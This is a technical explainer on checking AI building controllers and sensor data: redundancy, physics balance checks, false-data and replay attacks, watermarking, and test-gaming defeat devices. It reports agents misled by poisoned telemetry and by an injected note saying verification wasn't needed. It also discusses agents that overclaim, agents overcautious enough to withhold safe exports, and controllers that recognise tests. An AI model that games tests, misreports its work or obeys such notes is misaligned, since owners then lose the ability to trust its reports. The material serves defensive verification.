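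The usual arithmetic for standby devices doesn't hold when testing can disable them, as it did the switch at Buncefield. A switch that fails silently stays failed until someone tests it, so on average it is out of action for half the interval between tests. If it fails once in 20 years, it is out of action about 2.5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.2% with monthly tests. At Buncefield, however, more frequent testing would have created more chances to disable the switch. A test procedure needs to end with someone confirming that the device is back in service.

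The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on August 31, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes called the contractor, who never found the cause. Many of these episodes went unrecorded, and the site's operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

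Whether this counts as a common-cause failure is debatable. The two devices worked on different principles and failed for different reasons. But the same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site managers had neglected both. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that each device's weakness increased the reliance on the other, and that management never looked at the two together. Even if the two faults were unrelated, long-lasting faults are likely to overlap, and once the switch was disabled, the only protection left was a gauge that stuck about once a week.

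### Making sensors fail differently

Engineers reduce common-cause failures through diversity, which means choosing sensors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

| What to vary | Weakness that identical sensors share | A more diverse choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing principle | Two floats stick in the same sludge | A float and a radar gauge |
| Maker | A firmware bug or bad batch affects every unit | Units from two manufacturers with different electronics |
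| Location | One sunny wall or supply vent warms every thermometer | Sensors on different walls, with one in the return air duct |
| Data path | One gateway or logger alters or drops every signal | One sensor that reports directly to the owner's store |

A difference in maker is the hardest of these to verify, because two brands may sell the same component in different cases. The data path matters most when the controller itself is the concern. Sensors that differ in operating principle, maker and location still produce the same false report if they all feed one misconfigured logger, like the one in Zibo, or if one program rewrites all their readings.

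The Buncefield explosion suggests that redundant sensors should also be maintained separately. An owner can have a different contractor maintain the backup sensor, or at least avoid having one technician adjust both on the same visit, since someone who misunderstands one device may well misunderstand the other.

Using different kinds of sensors or placements can make small faults harder to detect. A thermometer in the return duct responds more slowly than one on the wall, and it measures a mixture of air from the whole room. The two will often differ when neither is broken, so the voting rule needs a wider tolerance. Two identical sensors side by side are better for detecting a slow drift of half a degree, but they are also the most likely to drift together.

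### When there is no trusted reader

A majority vote among three sensors relies on someone trustworthy seeing all three readings, and some systems have no such reader. Suppose a group of home batteries with no shared meter has to agree on how much power one of them, battery A, delivered. If A is faulty, it might report 5 kW to battery B and 3 kW to battery C.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that a group can tolerate $f$ arbitrarily faulty members only if it has at least $3f+1$ members. Tolerating one faulty member requires a group of at least four, and tolerating two requires at least seven. "Arbitrarily faulty" covers anything from crashing to sending contradictory messages on purpose.

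Three batteries aren't enough because B can't tell whether A or C is faulty. B received 5 kW from A, but C reports receiving 3 kW. B would get the same messages whether A sent different values or C misreported what it received. With a fourth battery, D, B has three versions of what A sent: its own, C's and D's. If A sent 3 kW to D, then B, C and D each have one 5 and two 3s, so they all choose 3 kW. If only C is faulty, the matching values from B and D outvote C's.

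The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Every member can send messages directly to every other, and the receiver knows who sent each one.
- Messages arrive within a known time.
- No more than $f$ members are faulty.
- Members have no digital signatures that others can't forge. Signatures would prevent C from misquoting A, and a smaller group could then reach agreement.

The result also guarantees agreement but not accuracy. The sound members will settle on one value, and if A is sound, it will be the value A sent. If A's power sensor reads 10% high, they will all agree on a figure that is 10% too high, even if the message is signed.

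Most building owners can avoid the problem by using their own logger as the trusted reader. Then $2f+1$ sensors are enough to outvote $f$ wrong ones, so three are enough for one fault. With or without a trusted reader, an owner has to count every channel the controller can alter as faulty. Outvoting a controller that can write to three channels takes four channels it can't alter if there is a trusted reader and seven if there isn't, so one properly independent meter is usually cheaper.

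### Keeping safety systems separate

To help prevent disasters, process industries such as refining and chemical manufacturing supplement ordinary control with a separate safety system that has its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process. The COMAH Competent Authority concludes from both Texas City and Buncefield that protection against overfilling should be independent of the instruments used for normal operation and should not depend on a person responding to an alarm. According to Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield*, the investigators called for automatic overfill prevention, with fail-safe sensors certified for use under the standard BS EN 61511.

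That standard, known internationally as IEC 61511, allows some sharing if an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. In general, a company that hasn't built its ordinary control system to the safety standard must keep the safety system separate enough that a fault in one can't disable the other. The usual danger in sharing a sensor is that one failure both creates a hazard and disables the protection against it. If a shared level gauge sticks, the controller overfills the tank and the alarm doesn't sound.

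Many buildings already have a small version of this arrangement. A boiler typically has a high-limit switch that cuts off the burner if the water gets too hot, whatever the building management system commands. When AI software takes over the control, the same separation has several practical consequences:

- The AI belongs on the ordinary control side, however well it performs. It may read a copy of the safety sensor's signal, but it should have no way to write to the safety system.
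- The safety logic should be a fixed limit that an engineer can test, such as "close the fuel valve above 95 °C". It shouldn't learn or accept remote updates from the AI's vendor.
- The safety system needs its own valve or breaker. If both systems act through one valve, a valve that sticks open defeats both.
- Only an authorized person should be able to change limits or bypass a sensor. At Buncefield, every member of the control room staff could change any setting in the gauge system, including the alarm levels, though there is no sign that this contributed to the accident.
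- An AI agent that manages work orders shouldn't be able to postpone a safety test or mark it as done. Agents that overclaim could otherwise leave a dead switch with a perfect maintenance record.

A capable AI controller may well notice a developing problem sooner than a fixed switch would. If it acts early within the ordinary system, the switch won't need to trip. The switch is still necessary because the AI, or a sensor it relies on, can be wrong.

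People and optimizing controllers can both come to rely on that backup. Supervisors at Buncefield used the alarms to control filling and sometimes let the level rise past them when storage was short. A controller optimized for output could similarly learn to run up to the trip point, where a small sensor error matters most. The owner should therefore investigate every trip as a failure of ordinary control, even if the safety system worked.

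The separation is easiest to arrange before the AI is installed, while the existing limit switches are still in place and somebody on site knows what they do. Neubauer and colleagues found no independent sensor watchdogs in current prototypes of language-model building control, so an owner can't assume that a new product will include them. A high-limit switch also doesn't verify reported performance. It can keep a boiler from overheating for years while the dashboard overstates the gas saved.

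## Checking readings against physical laws

Comparing thermometers only works if a room has several, but physical laws let operators compare readings of different quantities, many of which a building already records. Energy, mass and electric power have to balance. Water entering a tank either leaves it or raises the level, and the heat a chiller removes from a building has to come out at the cooling tower. If one reading in a balance is false, it will often be inconsistent with the others. Such a check could have exposed the false level reading at Texas City.

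A residual is the difference between a reading and the value that a physical model predicts from other readings. Working instruments give small residuals that scatter around zero.

### A chiller that looks too efficient

Suppose water flows through an office chiller at 10 kg per second and leaves 5 °C cooler than it arrived. The chiller is removing heat at

$$\dot{Q} = 10 \times 4.19 \times 5 \approx 210\ \text{kW}$$

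If the controller reports that the chiller is using 50 kW of electricity, its COP (heat removed per unit of electricity) is 210/50, or 4.2. If the controller reports 30 kW, the COP is 7.0.

A coefficient of performance (COP) of 7.0 is within the thermodynamic limit for a chiller that makes water at 7 °C (280 K) and gives off heat at 35 °C (308 K). The limit is the cold temperature divided by the difference between hot and cold, in kelvin, which here is 280/28, or 10. Real chillers fall well short of the limit, by an amount that varies with the machine, so the owner needs the manufacturer's performance curve, which gives the expected COP for each combination of load and temperatures. Some chillers do reach 7 at part load on a cool day, so the owner should look up the value for the conditions at the time of the reading.

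If the curve gives 4.3, the predicted electricity use is 210/4.3, or about 49 kW. The residual is then 1 kW for a reported 50 kW and −19 kW for a reported 30 kW.

Whether 19 kW is a lot depends on the errors in the prediction. If the flow meter has a standard uncertainty of 2%, each temperature sensor 0.1 °C (which makes 2.8% of a 5 °C difference) and the curve 5%, the combined uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2.8^2 + 5^2} \approx 6\%$$

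That is 3 kW, so a residual is significant above about 6 kW. The reported 30 kW fails by a wide margin. However, the false reading may be the flow rate rather than the power. If the water was flowing at 6 kg per second, the chiller was removing only 126 kW of heat, and 30 kW of electricity would be about right.

The cooling tower provides a second check that needs no performance curve, because the heat arriving there must equal the heat removed from the building plus the electricity the chiller uses. If the tower's water carries away 260 kW and 210 kW of that came from the building, the chiller should be using 50 kW. This estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so the same sensor errors give it an uncertainty of about 11 kW. A report of 30 kW would look odd, but the 20 kW gap is slightly below the usual threshold of twice the uncertainty.

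These checks are cheap because they use existing sensors, but they only catch large errors. The performance-curve check has a threshold of about 12% of the predicted figure, which is 100 kWh a day for the chiller with the disputed saving of 92 kWh a day. The entire saving could therefore be false and the readings would still pass. Averaging over many days won't correct a performance curve that is wrong for that machine.

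### Results from water-treatment testbeds

Water plants have supplied much of the evidence on balance checks, because researchers can run real attacks on small working plants. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, used data from SWaT, a purification plant with 51 sensors and actuators. Their software learned two kinds of rule from a recording of normal operation. One kind requires the level in a tank to change by the amount that the metered flows imply:

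$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta t}{A}\left(\sum Q_{\text{in}} - \sum Q_{\text{out}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the level, $A$ is the tank's cross-sectional area, $Q$ is a flow and $\Delta t$ is the interval between readings, which is five seconds. The other kind of rule requires a running pump to deliver about its usual flow and a stopped pump to deliver none.

The software set each rule's tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that only one in a thousand normal readings exceeded. It rejected a batch if more than 1% of the rows broke a rule. None of 25 honest batches from three water systems failed, and the worst had violations in 0.51% of its rows. But the sample is small, and a true false-alarm rate of 11% would still produce no rejections in 25 batches about one time in twenty.

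Detection was much less reliable. Five rules caught 12 of the 35 attacks in SWaT's records, and nine rules caught 20. One of the detected attacks made a tank's level reading fall steadily while the flow meters showed the tank filling. Such rules miss changes small enough to pass as normal noise and attacks on parts of the plant that have no meters.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) reports a similar detection rate for attacks by invited teams on a water testbed. Physical rules detected 10 of 18 attacks immediately. Six of the eight missed attacks caused no abnormal behaviour in the physical process while the researchers were watching.

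Heating and cooling systems may need more manual work. Nijsse and colleagues also tried their software on data from a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, where it found no pump rules and only three weak balances, so it accepted every batch. The software looks only for linear relationships, but a heat balance multiplies a flow by a temperature difference. A building owner will probably have to ask an engineer to write the heat balances.

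### State estimation and the bad-data test

Grid operators have checked readings against physics for decades, on a far larger scale. They can't measure everything that matters on a network, so they use a state estimator to infer the rest from the meters they do have. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, set out the simplified linear version:

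$$z = Hx + e$$

The list $z$ contains the $m$ meter readings, $x$ contains the $n$ unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and $e$ contains the meter errors. The matrix $H$ comes from the layout of the network and specifies what each meter should read for a given state. There are more readings than unknowns, so no state fits all of them exactly. Weighted least squares picks the state $\hat{x}$ that minimizes

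$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(\frac{z_i - (H\hat{x})_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard uncertainty of meter $i$. An accurate meter has a small $\sigma_i$, so it has more influence on the answer.

A building with a main meter and two submeters works like a small grid. The submeters read 60 and 40 kW, the main meter reads 106 kW, and each has a standard uncertainty of 1 kW. The two unknowns are the true loads on the two circuits. Least squares spreads the 6 kW mismatch evenly across the three meters and estimates the loads at 62 and 42 kW, for a total of 104 kW. Each reading then differs from its estimate by 2 kW, so $J$ is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

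If all the meters are sound and their errors are normally distributed, $J$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m - n$ degrees of freedom. With three meters and two unknowns, there is one degree of freedom, so a threshold of 6.6 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. A value of 12 is above this threshold and therefore indicates bad data.

The test can't identify the bad meter here because all three residuals are the same size. On a grid with many spare meters, the bad meter usually has the largest residual relative to its normal scatter, so the program removes it and repeats the estimate. The estimate also depends on $H$ being right, and MISO's estimator failed in August 2003 because its model was out of date.

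### False data that pass the test

In 2009, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the grid's current configuration and can alter enough of the right meters can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residuals. The chi-square test can't detect such an attack because it checks only whether the readings agree with one another and with the network model, and false readings can meet both conditions.

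The attack is hard to carry out. An attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes often through maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in the control center. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Liu and colleagues also used a linear approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids, and they concluded that such attacks posed no immediate threat to real grids. But the attack required fairly few meters. In simulations of a network with 1,122 meters, controlling ten was usually enough to falsify one chosen quantity.

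The requirements are much easier to meet when the party under suspicion runs the system. A vendor whose software collects and stores the readings and holds the model of the building already has both the knowledge and the access. If that vendor's figures pass a bad-data test, this is weak evidence that they are accurate, for the same reason that votes among sensors behind one gateway are weak evidence.

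Most published defences secure some of the meters. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (Bobba, Rogers and colleagues, 2010) showed that protecting a basic set of measurements, just enough to determine the whole state, is both necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. That set is two of the three meters in the miniature grid and about 300 of the 1,122 in the simulated network, which would be expensive to secure. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers a fast method for choosing which meters to protect first, and another for placing secure phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly.

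Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that most of this work assumes a meter can be made perfectly safe. In their model, how well a meter is protected depends on how much the defender spends on it, and they look for the cheapest adequate plan. In *ROAM* (2026), the estimator keeps changing which sensor streams it uses, so an attacker doesn't know which readings have to match. This hinders an outsider more than it hinders a controller that supplies every stream.

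### Using independent meters to overrule the estimate

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tests what a few independent meters add on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The installations' operators ask to export more power, which raises the voltage nearby. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage at any point on the grid above 1.05 times its nominal value. A program called a gate predicts the effect of each request from an estimate of the grid's state, then approves or rejects it. That estimate relies partly on readings from the solar equipment, and Xia replaced those readings with coordinated false data.

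The false data raised the chi-square statistic by a median of 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 typically needed to trigger the alarm.

| What the gate relied on | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests rejected, with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same, after asking the solar equipment again | 94% | 3% |
| The same as the first row, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
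| The same as the first row, plus independent meters and a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

The last gate reads the voltage at up to four customers' electricity meters, chosen where the request should raise it most. The attacker can't alter these meters. The gate adds the predicted rise to each reading and approves the request only if every total stays within the limit. It then tries a quarter or half of the requested change and checks that the voltage responds as predicted.

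A 22% false-rejection rate would annoy solar owners, but Xia deliberately chose hard cases, in which every safe request came within 1% of the voltage limit. The direct meter check caused nearly all of the false rejections, and it rarely rejected requests that left a margin of more than 0.5%.

How the gate used the independent readings mattered as much as having them. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, it weighed them against the false ones, so the estimate moved only about a sixth of the way back toward the true state. With both methods set to a similar false-rejection rate, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%.

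The independent check also had weaknesses. When Xia let the attacker tailor the false data to each gate, unsafe approvals rose to 20% for the direct check with the trial and to 78% for the estimator with the extra readings. Honest record-keeping mistakes also led to unsafe approvals. When the grid's records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the three electrical phases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent one approved 12%.

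### Recordings of normal operation

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It recorded sensor readings during normal operation and played them back to the monitoring system, so the operators' screens showed normal operation while it ran the centrifuges in ways that damaged them. Analysts outside Iran have estimated that the plant lost about 1,000 centrifuges. The National Research Council notes that some ordinary facilities may use the same model of controller.

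Recorded readings are hard to catch with balance checks because the plant was obeying physical laws when they were recorded. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems using robust physical watermarking* (Weerakkody, Mo and Sinopoli, 2014) explains that readings replayed from a plant in steady operation are statistically correct and can get past ordinary detectors. Nijsse and colleagues saw the same thing when they shuffled segments of honest data. At most 0.36% of the rows broke a rule, all at the joins between segments, so the batches passed.

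A live reading from outside the recording can still expose replayed telemetry. A chiller log recorded on a mild day won't match the weather on a hot day, and a separate electricity meter will show how much power the chiller is drawing now.

In June 2013, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin, with the owner's permission, sent false satellite-navigation signals to the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The navigation system showed the yacht drifting off course, and when the crew corrected for this, they steered it off its real course. The electronic chart showed a straight track, but the yacht's wake curved.

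A navigator can check for a spoofed satellite position by comparing it with the position calculated from compass heading and speed. Ocean currents make this check less useful, because they push a ship away from its calculated position and the tolerance has to allow for that. Grid operators also have reason to care about satellite spoofing, because phasor measurement units usually get their time from navigation satellites.

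### Watermarking the commands

Physical watermarking, which Mo and Sinopoli proposed in 2009, is a way to detect replayed sensor readings. The defender adds a small random signal to the controller's commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. For example, the defender could make a classroom's hot-water valve open slightly more or less than the controller commanded, changing the amount at random every five minutes. The room should warm and cool very slightly in response. A recording from last week would show the response to last week's random signal, which doesn't match today's.

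*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) shows why the watermark is necessary. Without it, if an attacker replays a recording made under similar conditions, the residuals are statistically indistinguishable from normal ones, so no threshold can separate them.

The random signal has to be small enough not to bother anyone, so it takes time to find the echo. Let the watermark change each temperature reading by a typical amount $s$, against other random variation of size $\sigma$. Over $n$ readings, the expected echo stands out from the noise by

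$$\frac{s\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. With $s$ = 0.05 °C and $\sigma$ = 0.2 °C, reaching three standard deviations takes 144 readings, or 12 hours. A threshold halfway between "echo present" and "echo absent" would then give false alarms about 7% of the time and miss a replay about as often. Doubling the watermark cuts the time to three hours, but the room temperature and the valve both move twice as much.

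Every watermark therefore reduces control accuracy, uses energy or adds wear to some degree. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) treats choosing a watermark as an optimization problem that balances detection against lost performance, though its tests are simulations.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that steers by camera while avoiding a moving human arm. Partway through some runs, the researchers replaced the live camera images with a recording. A learned model predicted how the image should change after each watermarked command, and the detector compared that prediction with the images it received.

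The detector caught 29 of 30 replays with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none without it. In a separate test, stopping the robot after persistent signs of a replay cut the runs in which it came within 3 cm of the human arm from 20 of 30 to none.

The detector's weak point was false alarms, which it raised in 6 of 30 honest runs. If one run in a thousand involved a replay, only about one alarm in 200 would be real. That might be tolerable for a robot that works beside a person and can pause and restart, but a building engineer would soon stop responding to the alarms.

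Watermarking also assumes that the attacker can't see the random signal, as Parameshwaran and colleagues acknowledge. The controller usually adds the signal itself, so a suspect controller could in principle report the expected echo, and finding it wouldn't show that the readings are genuine. To check the controller with a watermark, the owner would need a separate device between the controller and the valve to add the signal, and separate software to look for the echo in readings that the controller can't alter. An owner who can arrange all that could probably install an independent meter instead.

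An echo also does not show that a reading is accurate, because a thermometer that reads one degree high will rise and fall with the watermark exactly as a correct one would.

### AI agents that read false telemetry

*Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier, 2025) describes research in which false telemetry misled language-model agents that monitor computer systems and fix faults. The agents took harmful actions, such as replacing a software package with an older, vulnerable version. The researchers also built a filter that cleans the telemetry before the agent reads it, and report that it reliably blocked these attacks without affecting the agents' normal work.

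Xia's experiments on the solar grid are closer to physical control, and the agents did better than expected. Three Claude models decided whether to approve export requests, using the state estimate, the prediction program and a tool for reading the independent meters. When the solar data were false, a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request. The agents read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false data caused a violation. When the meters read higher than the estimate, the agents trimmed, rejected or escalated the request.

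Text misled the three models more easily than numbers did. When Xia added a note from the solar operator saying that verification wasn't required, Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The note did not mislead Opus 5.5. With no attacker involved, wrong phase records led to four violations by Haiku and one by Sonnet, out of 23 unsafe requests each.

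Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the power that operators could safely have exported. The trusting script combined with the independent gate released 96%.

Placing the gate outside the agents removed seven of their violations and added none. In a later test, Xia let Haiku and Sonnet use the gate as a tool, and they did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Requiring the gate's approval didn't reduce violations further, because the gate had wrongly passed nearly all of the remaining ones. A compulsory check is still safer for an owner who doesn't know how diligent an agent is. The script that never consulted the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though the compulsory check also blocked all its exports.

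Agents can also mislead each other without any attack. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a chain of three agents on a rural grid. One forecasts, one estimates voltages and one sends commands to batteries and generators. In the worst case, a unit or scaling error in the last agent's message pushed the voltage to 1.067 times nominal, although every measurement was correct. The paper's checker calculates residuals between the agents' claims, the measurements and a model of the grid. With the checker, the voltage at the same step was 1.043 times nominal, within the limit of 1.05.

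When no errors were planted, the checker's false-alarm rate stayed within 0.17 percentage points of its target. It did better than the best of the six simpler detectors in the main comparison, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a simpler detector may be enough for an owner. The checker missed most out-of-date messages that were consistent with one another, because readings that were once correct still satisfy the physical laws. A timestamp added by the sensor, rather than by the software that forwards the reading, would help catch them.

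## Testing a system that may recognise the test

A machine's readings can satisfy every physical law and still mislead if the machine ran unusually well because someone was testing it. Standard tests are especially vulnerable to this because they fix the temperature, load and timing, and the authorities publish the details. The conditions are fixed so that every laboratory gets the same result and buyers and regulators can compare products fairly.

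FTP-75, the main US test of car emissions in city driving, runs a car on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, through a set pattern of speeds lasting 1,877 seconds and covering 11.04 miles. Ordinary driving almost never matches that pattern. The engine's software already reads speed, distance and temperature, so it has enough information to distinguish the test from ordinary driving.

A defeat device is hardware or software that makes a product perform better under test than in normal use.

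### Volkswagen on the rollers and on the road

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on American roads and measured their exhaust with portable equipment. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work and published it in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on a dynamometer. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it unlikely that the portable equipment was overstating emissions.

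California's air regulator began an investigation, and in December 2014 Volkswagen recalled nearly 500,000 US cars for a software update that was supposed to fix their high emissions on the road. When the regulator retested cars the following May, those emissions were still too high. The regulator's engineers then changed the laboratory test. They used the same kind of rollers and instruments as in the test the cars had passed, but ran one phase of the standard cycle over and over, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose as the run went on.

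Federal and Californian regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company provided an explanation, and in early September 2015 it admitted that it had installed a defeat device. On September 18, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the device worked. The engine software compared the car's progress with the patterns of known emissions tests. It ran the emission controls fully while the drive matched a test and turned some of them down when it didn't. With those controls turned down, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

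Volkswagen had a practical reason to turn down its emissions controls. Sending exhaust gas back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to a New York state complaint that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, but the rules required 120,000. Building control involves similar trade-offs between comfort, energy use and wear.

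Contag and colleagues also found a defeat device in Fiat Chrysler's diesel Fiat 500X that relied on a timer rather than recognising a particular test. Emissions tests are short, so the software allowed higher emissions later in the drive. A longer test would have exposed it.

### Household appliances

The Volkswagen scandal led the European Union to fund ANTICSS, a project that ran from 2018 to 2021 and looked for similar behaviour in household appliances. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) is the project's final report. ANTICSS asked 278 experts for suspicious examples and received 39. After it removed duplicates and ordinary rule-breaking, 18 suspect cases in eight product groups remained.

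Laboratories then tested 24 models, three from each group. Six showed some form of circumvention, which ANTICSS classed as outright in one case and borderline in the other five. The project had chosen models likely to show the behaviour, so six out of 24 is not an estimate of how common circumvention is among appliances in general.

| Product | What the standard test measured | What the altered test found | Class |
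|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 16 place settings, after the laboratory removed or moved accessories | 12 fit in the machine as sold, so energy per setting was 29% higher | Circumvention |
| Washing machine | Low energy use at full and half load | Much higher use at loads in between | Borderline |
| Two ovens | Volume without the shelf guides | In one, 13% less volume with the guides in place | Borderline |
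| Another oven | Energy use in eco mode | The oven cooled from about 190 °C to 89 °C during the energy measurement | Borderline |
| Refrigerator | Energy use with the door never opened, so the display stayed off | 10% more energy with the display on, enough to lose one efficiency class | Borderline |

None of the six was shown to contain hidden software that detected a test. ANTICSS looked for such software in washing machines and tumble driers by slightly changing the laboratory conditions, and found no sign of it in the models tested.

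The manufacturers had simpler options. The dishwasher's manufacturer instructed laboratories, but not customers, to remove a rack and split the cutlery basket. The ovens' manuals included a recipe, such as one for yoghurt, that required removing the shelf guides, so the test standard required the laboratory to remove them before measuring the volume. The refrigerator's display switched off if the door stayed closed for 24 hours. This saves energy when the owners are on holiday, but the door also stayed closed throughout the standard test.

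ANTICSS calls a model borderline when the favourable behaviour can also occur in a customer's home, even if it rarely does. The distinction is hard to apply to the washing machine, which had a rated capacity of 10 kg:

| Load | Energy per wash |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh |
| **5 kg (standard half load)** | **0.55 kWh** |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh |
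| **10 kg (standard full load)** | **0.81 kWh** |

A 6 kg wash used more energy than a 10 kg one. The machine may have weighed the laundry and reacted to the exact test loads, which would be circumvention. Or the engineers may have tuned it at the two loads the standard measures and neglected the rest, in which case a customer who washes 5 kg gets the same benefit. The energy figures don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the owner's machine uses more energy in most washes than the label suggests.

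A function that improves a product's test results isn't proof of cheating. One television dimmed its screen during the fast cuts of the standard test video, which reduced its power from about 95 to 85 watts. But the manufacturer had declared 110 watts, so the dimming didn't improve the television's energy label, and ANTICSS cleared the model.

### How an altered test works

ANTICSS changed only the suspected condition and kept everything else as close as possible to the standard. If someone suspects that a washing machine favours two particular loads, the altered test uses different loads but the same programme and water temperature. A large change in the result is then hard to explain unless the machine does favour those two loads.

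As its threshold for "large", the project used the tolerances that EU market inspectors already apply when they check a declared value. The dishwasher's 29% was well outside them. ANTICSS used its altered tests to find models that deserved closer study. It didn't establish that the tests give the same result every time or in every laboratory, and it didn't consider them suitable for legal enforcement.

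The same approach works on a building controller. If the vendor demonstrates a chiller at full load and half load, the owner can ask for a run at 60%. If the acceptance test lasts an hour, someone can leave the instruments in place until the next day. The results should differ from the vendor's by about as much as the manufacturer's performance curve predicts.

### What EU product law prohibits

EU ecodesign regulations published since 2019 ban products designed to detect a test and automatically change their performance to get a better result. The EU's energy-labelling law also bans software or hardware that automatically changes a product's performance under test conditions.

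These rules target Volkswagen's method, but they don't clearly cover the dishwasher, because it didn't detect the test. ANTICSS therefore recommended a broader ban that would also cover alterations made by hand or set in advance for the test, and products programmed to perform worse soon after a customer starts using them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024), which replaced the old ecodesign framework, has an article on circumvention and worsening performance that also covers products pre-set to perform better during testing and special instructions for testers.

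Proving that a product was designed to do well only under test is still difficult, as the washing machine example shows. A building owner can avoid needing that proof with a contract that requires the promised performance at any load within a stated range, whatever the reason for a shortfall.

### Measuring in ordinary use

Portable equipment exposed Volkswagen because it measured the cars' emissions on the road. Europe has since made on-road tests part of car approval. These tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and the driver affect the result, so regulators need a wider margin before they can call a car non-compliant. Volkswagen's emissions were so far over the limit that this hardly mattered. A car that emits 20% more on the road than in the laboratory would be much harder to judge.

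On-road tests also cover only the conditions that happen to occur. In a paper proposing simpler vehicle rules, the European Commission recommended dropping a laboratory emissions test at −7 °C because on-road tests already allow temperatures that low. Of the 44 organisations that commented, 40 wanted the test simplified or removed. The three that objected pointed out that −7 °C is uncommon in much of Europe, so few on-road tests would take place in such cold. For the same reason, the owner of a heating controller may need to test deliberately how it handles the coldest night of the decade.

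In a building, the equivalent of on-road testing is to put a portable meter on the chiller during a normal working week. The vendor should not be able to see the readings, and preferably should not know which week the meter is there.

### Varied and unannounced tests

People can respond to a predictable test without any software. In the US air monitoring that Zou studied, the EPA published the one-day-in-six schedule in advance, and satellite data showed about 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days.

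A six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often, so the difference can't come from weekend traffic. The difference was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a city was at risk of breaking federal standards. Local governments also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which is legal and suggests that they helped coordinate the reductions.

An average of 1.6% is small, and most places had little reason to react on most days. But a building owner whose technician always visits on the first Monday of the month creates the same opportunity.

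Random timing removes it. Suppose a controller lets rooms get too warm during 10% of working hours. The chance that at least one of $n$ randomly timed checks catches it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^n$$

Seven checks give about a 50% chance of catching a misbehaving controller, and 22 checks give a 90% chance. If the owner always checks on schedule and the controller behaves well whenever a check is due, no number of checks will catch it.

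Comparing announced and unannounced checks can also reveal whether the announcement matters. Say that rooms are 0.3 °C from their setpoint on average in 12 announced checks and 1.1 °C in 12 unannounced ones, and that individual checks typically vary by 0.6 °C. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.6 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 0.24\ \text{°C}$$

The gap of 0.8 °C is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the building staff may have caused it. If they close the windows and clear the vents before an announced visit, the rooms will improve even though the controller has done nothing differently.

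Unannounced tests have some drawbacks. A technician who arrives without notice may find the plant room locked or the chiller switched off for repair, and a test that pushes equipment to its limits can be dangerous if the operators don't know about it. An owner can usually keep the date from the vendor and still tell whoever is responsible for safety. Grid operators face a similar choice about giving notice when they test whether customers really cut their demand on request.

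### Inspecting the software

A test can only observe what a machine does while the test is running, but its software may show what it would do at other times. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched Volkswagen Group engine software for the logic that compares a drive with a known test pattern. They analysed 926 firmware images, which are complete copies of the software in an engine's control unit, and found potential defeat devices in 406. (Those are the paper's headline figures. Its results section counts 924 images successfully analysed out of 963.)

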